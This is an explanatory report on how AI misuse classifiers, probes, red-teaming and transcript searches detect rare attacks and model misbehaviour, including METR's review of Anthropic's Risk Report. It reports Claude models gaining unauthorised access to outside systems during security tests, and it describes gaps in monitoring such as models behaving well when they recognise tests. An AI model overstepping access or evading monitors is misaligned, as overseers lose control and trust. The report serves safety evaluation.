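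The system ran on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which tests a system alongside the existing service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If only one request in 100,000 was harmful, as in the earlier illustration, at most one flag in 50 could have been correct. The probe alone cleared the other 94.5% of traffic, so nobody can tell from these figures how many attacks it missed.

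Evidence about misses comes from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. An earlier probe for Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of stored attacks succeed when tested on attacks by people whose work was not in the training data. It did nearly as well as a classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but more often flagged harmless scientific requests. The researchers cut the conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, so they did not test the extreme lengths at which some Gemini probes failed.

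The probe's scores also correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than the scores of two language-model classifiers did with each other. This supports the idea that a probe and a language model make different mistakes. Averaging their scores worked considerably better than using either alone.

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the complete system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An older system without probes had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, red-teamers would find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that the new system is harder to defeat. It does show that a system with a linear probe as its first line of defence can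 withstand a lot of deliberate attack.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation is about biology, then examines the biology conversations with a system that uses more compute. A topic is probably easier to recognise than harmful intent, but a classifier like this could still miss a request whose subject is disguised.

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to choose training transcripts for people to read. The autoencoder can be useful for this even if it misses many relevant ones. Measuring its miss rate would require reading a sample of the transcripts it did not select.

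### Searching for incidents among millions of transcripts

Misbehaviour by the model can be even rarer than attacks by users. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

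Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The AI-assisted search for those transcripts had missed another set containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

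Finding all four incidents is limited evidence that the search would catch others. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The incidents were also alike, since all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A serious incident without the signs that the first stage looked for would never have reached Claude.

A detector can also miss dangerous inputs because it is not running on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover these chats for eleven months. A more faithful proxy would not have closed this gap in coverage.

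### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a broad range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under narrow conditions that tests might miss. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also considers the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment low, but it is less confident about this and acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

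The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points out that the company discovered the unintended internet access only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the company's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

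METR describes its October review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. For METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also provided other materials.

The October review concerns a broad argument that also depends on what the models can do, how they behave in tests and whether monitoring covers their work. It does not measure how well any probe or sparse autoencoder works. Monitoring could miss misalignment because a model behaves well when it recognises a test, because nobody is monitoring the relevant activity, or because a proxy represents the model's activations inaccurately. Only the last of these is a failure of fidelity. But the review implies that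 a lack of alarms from any kind of detector is weak evidence of safety until someone has tested that detector on the behaviour it is supposed to catch.
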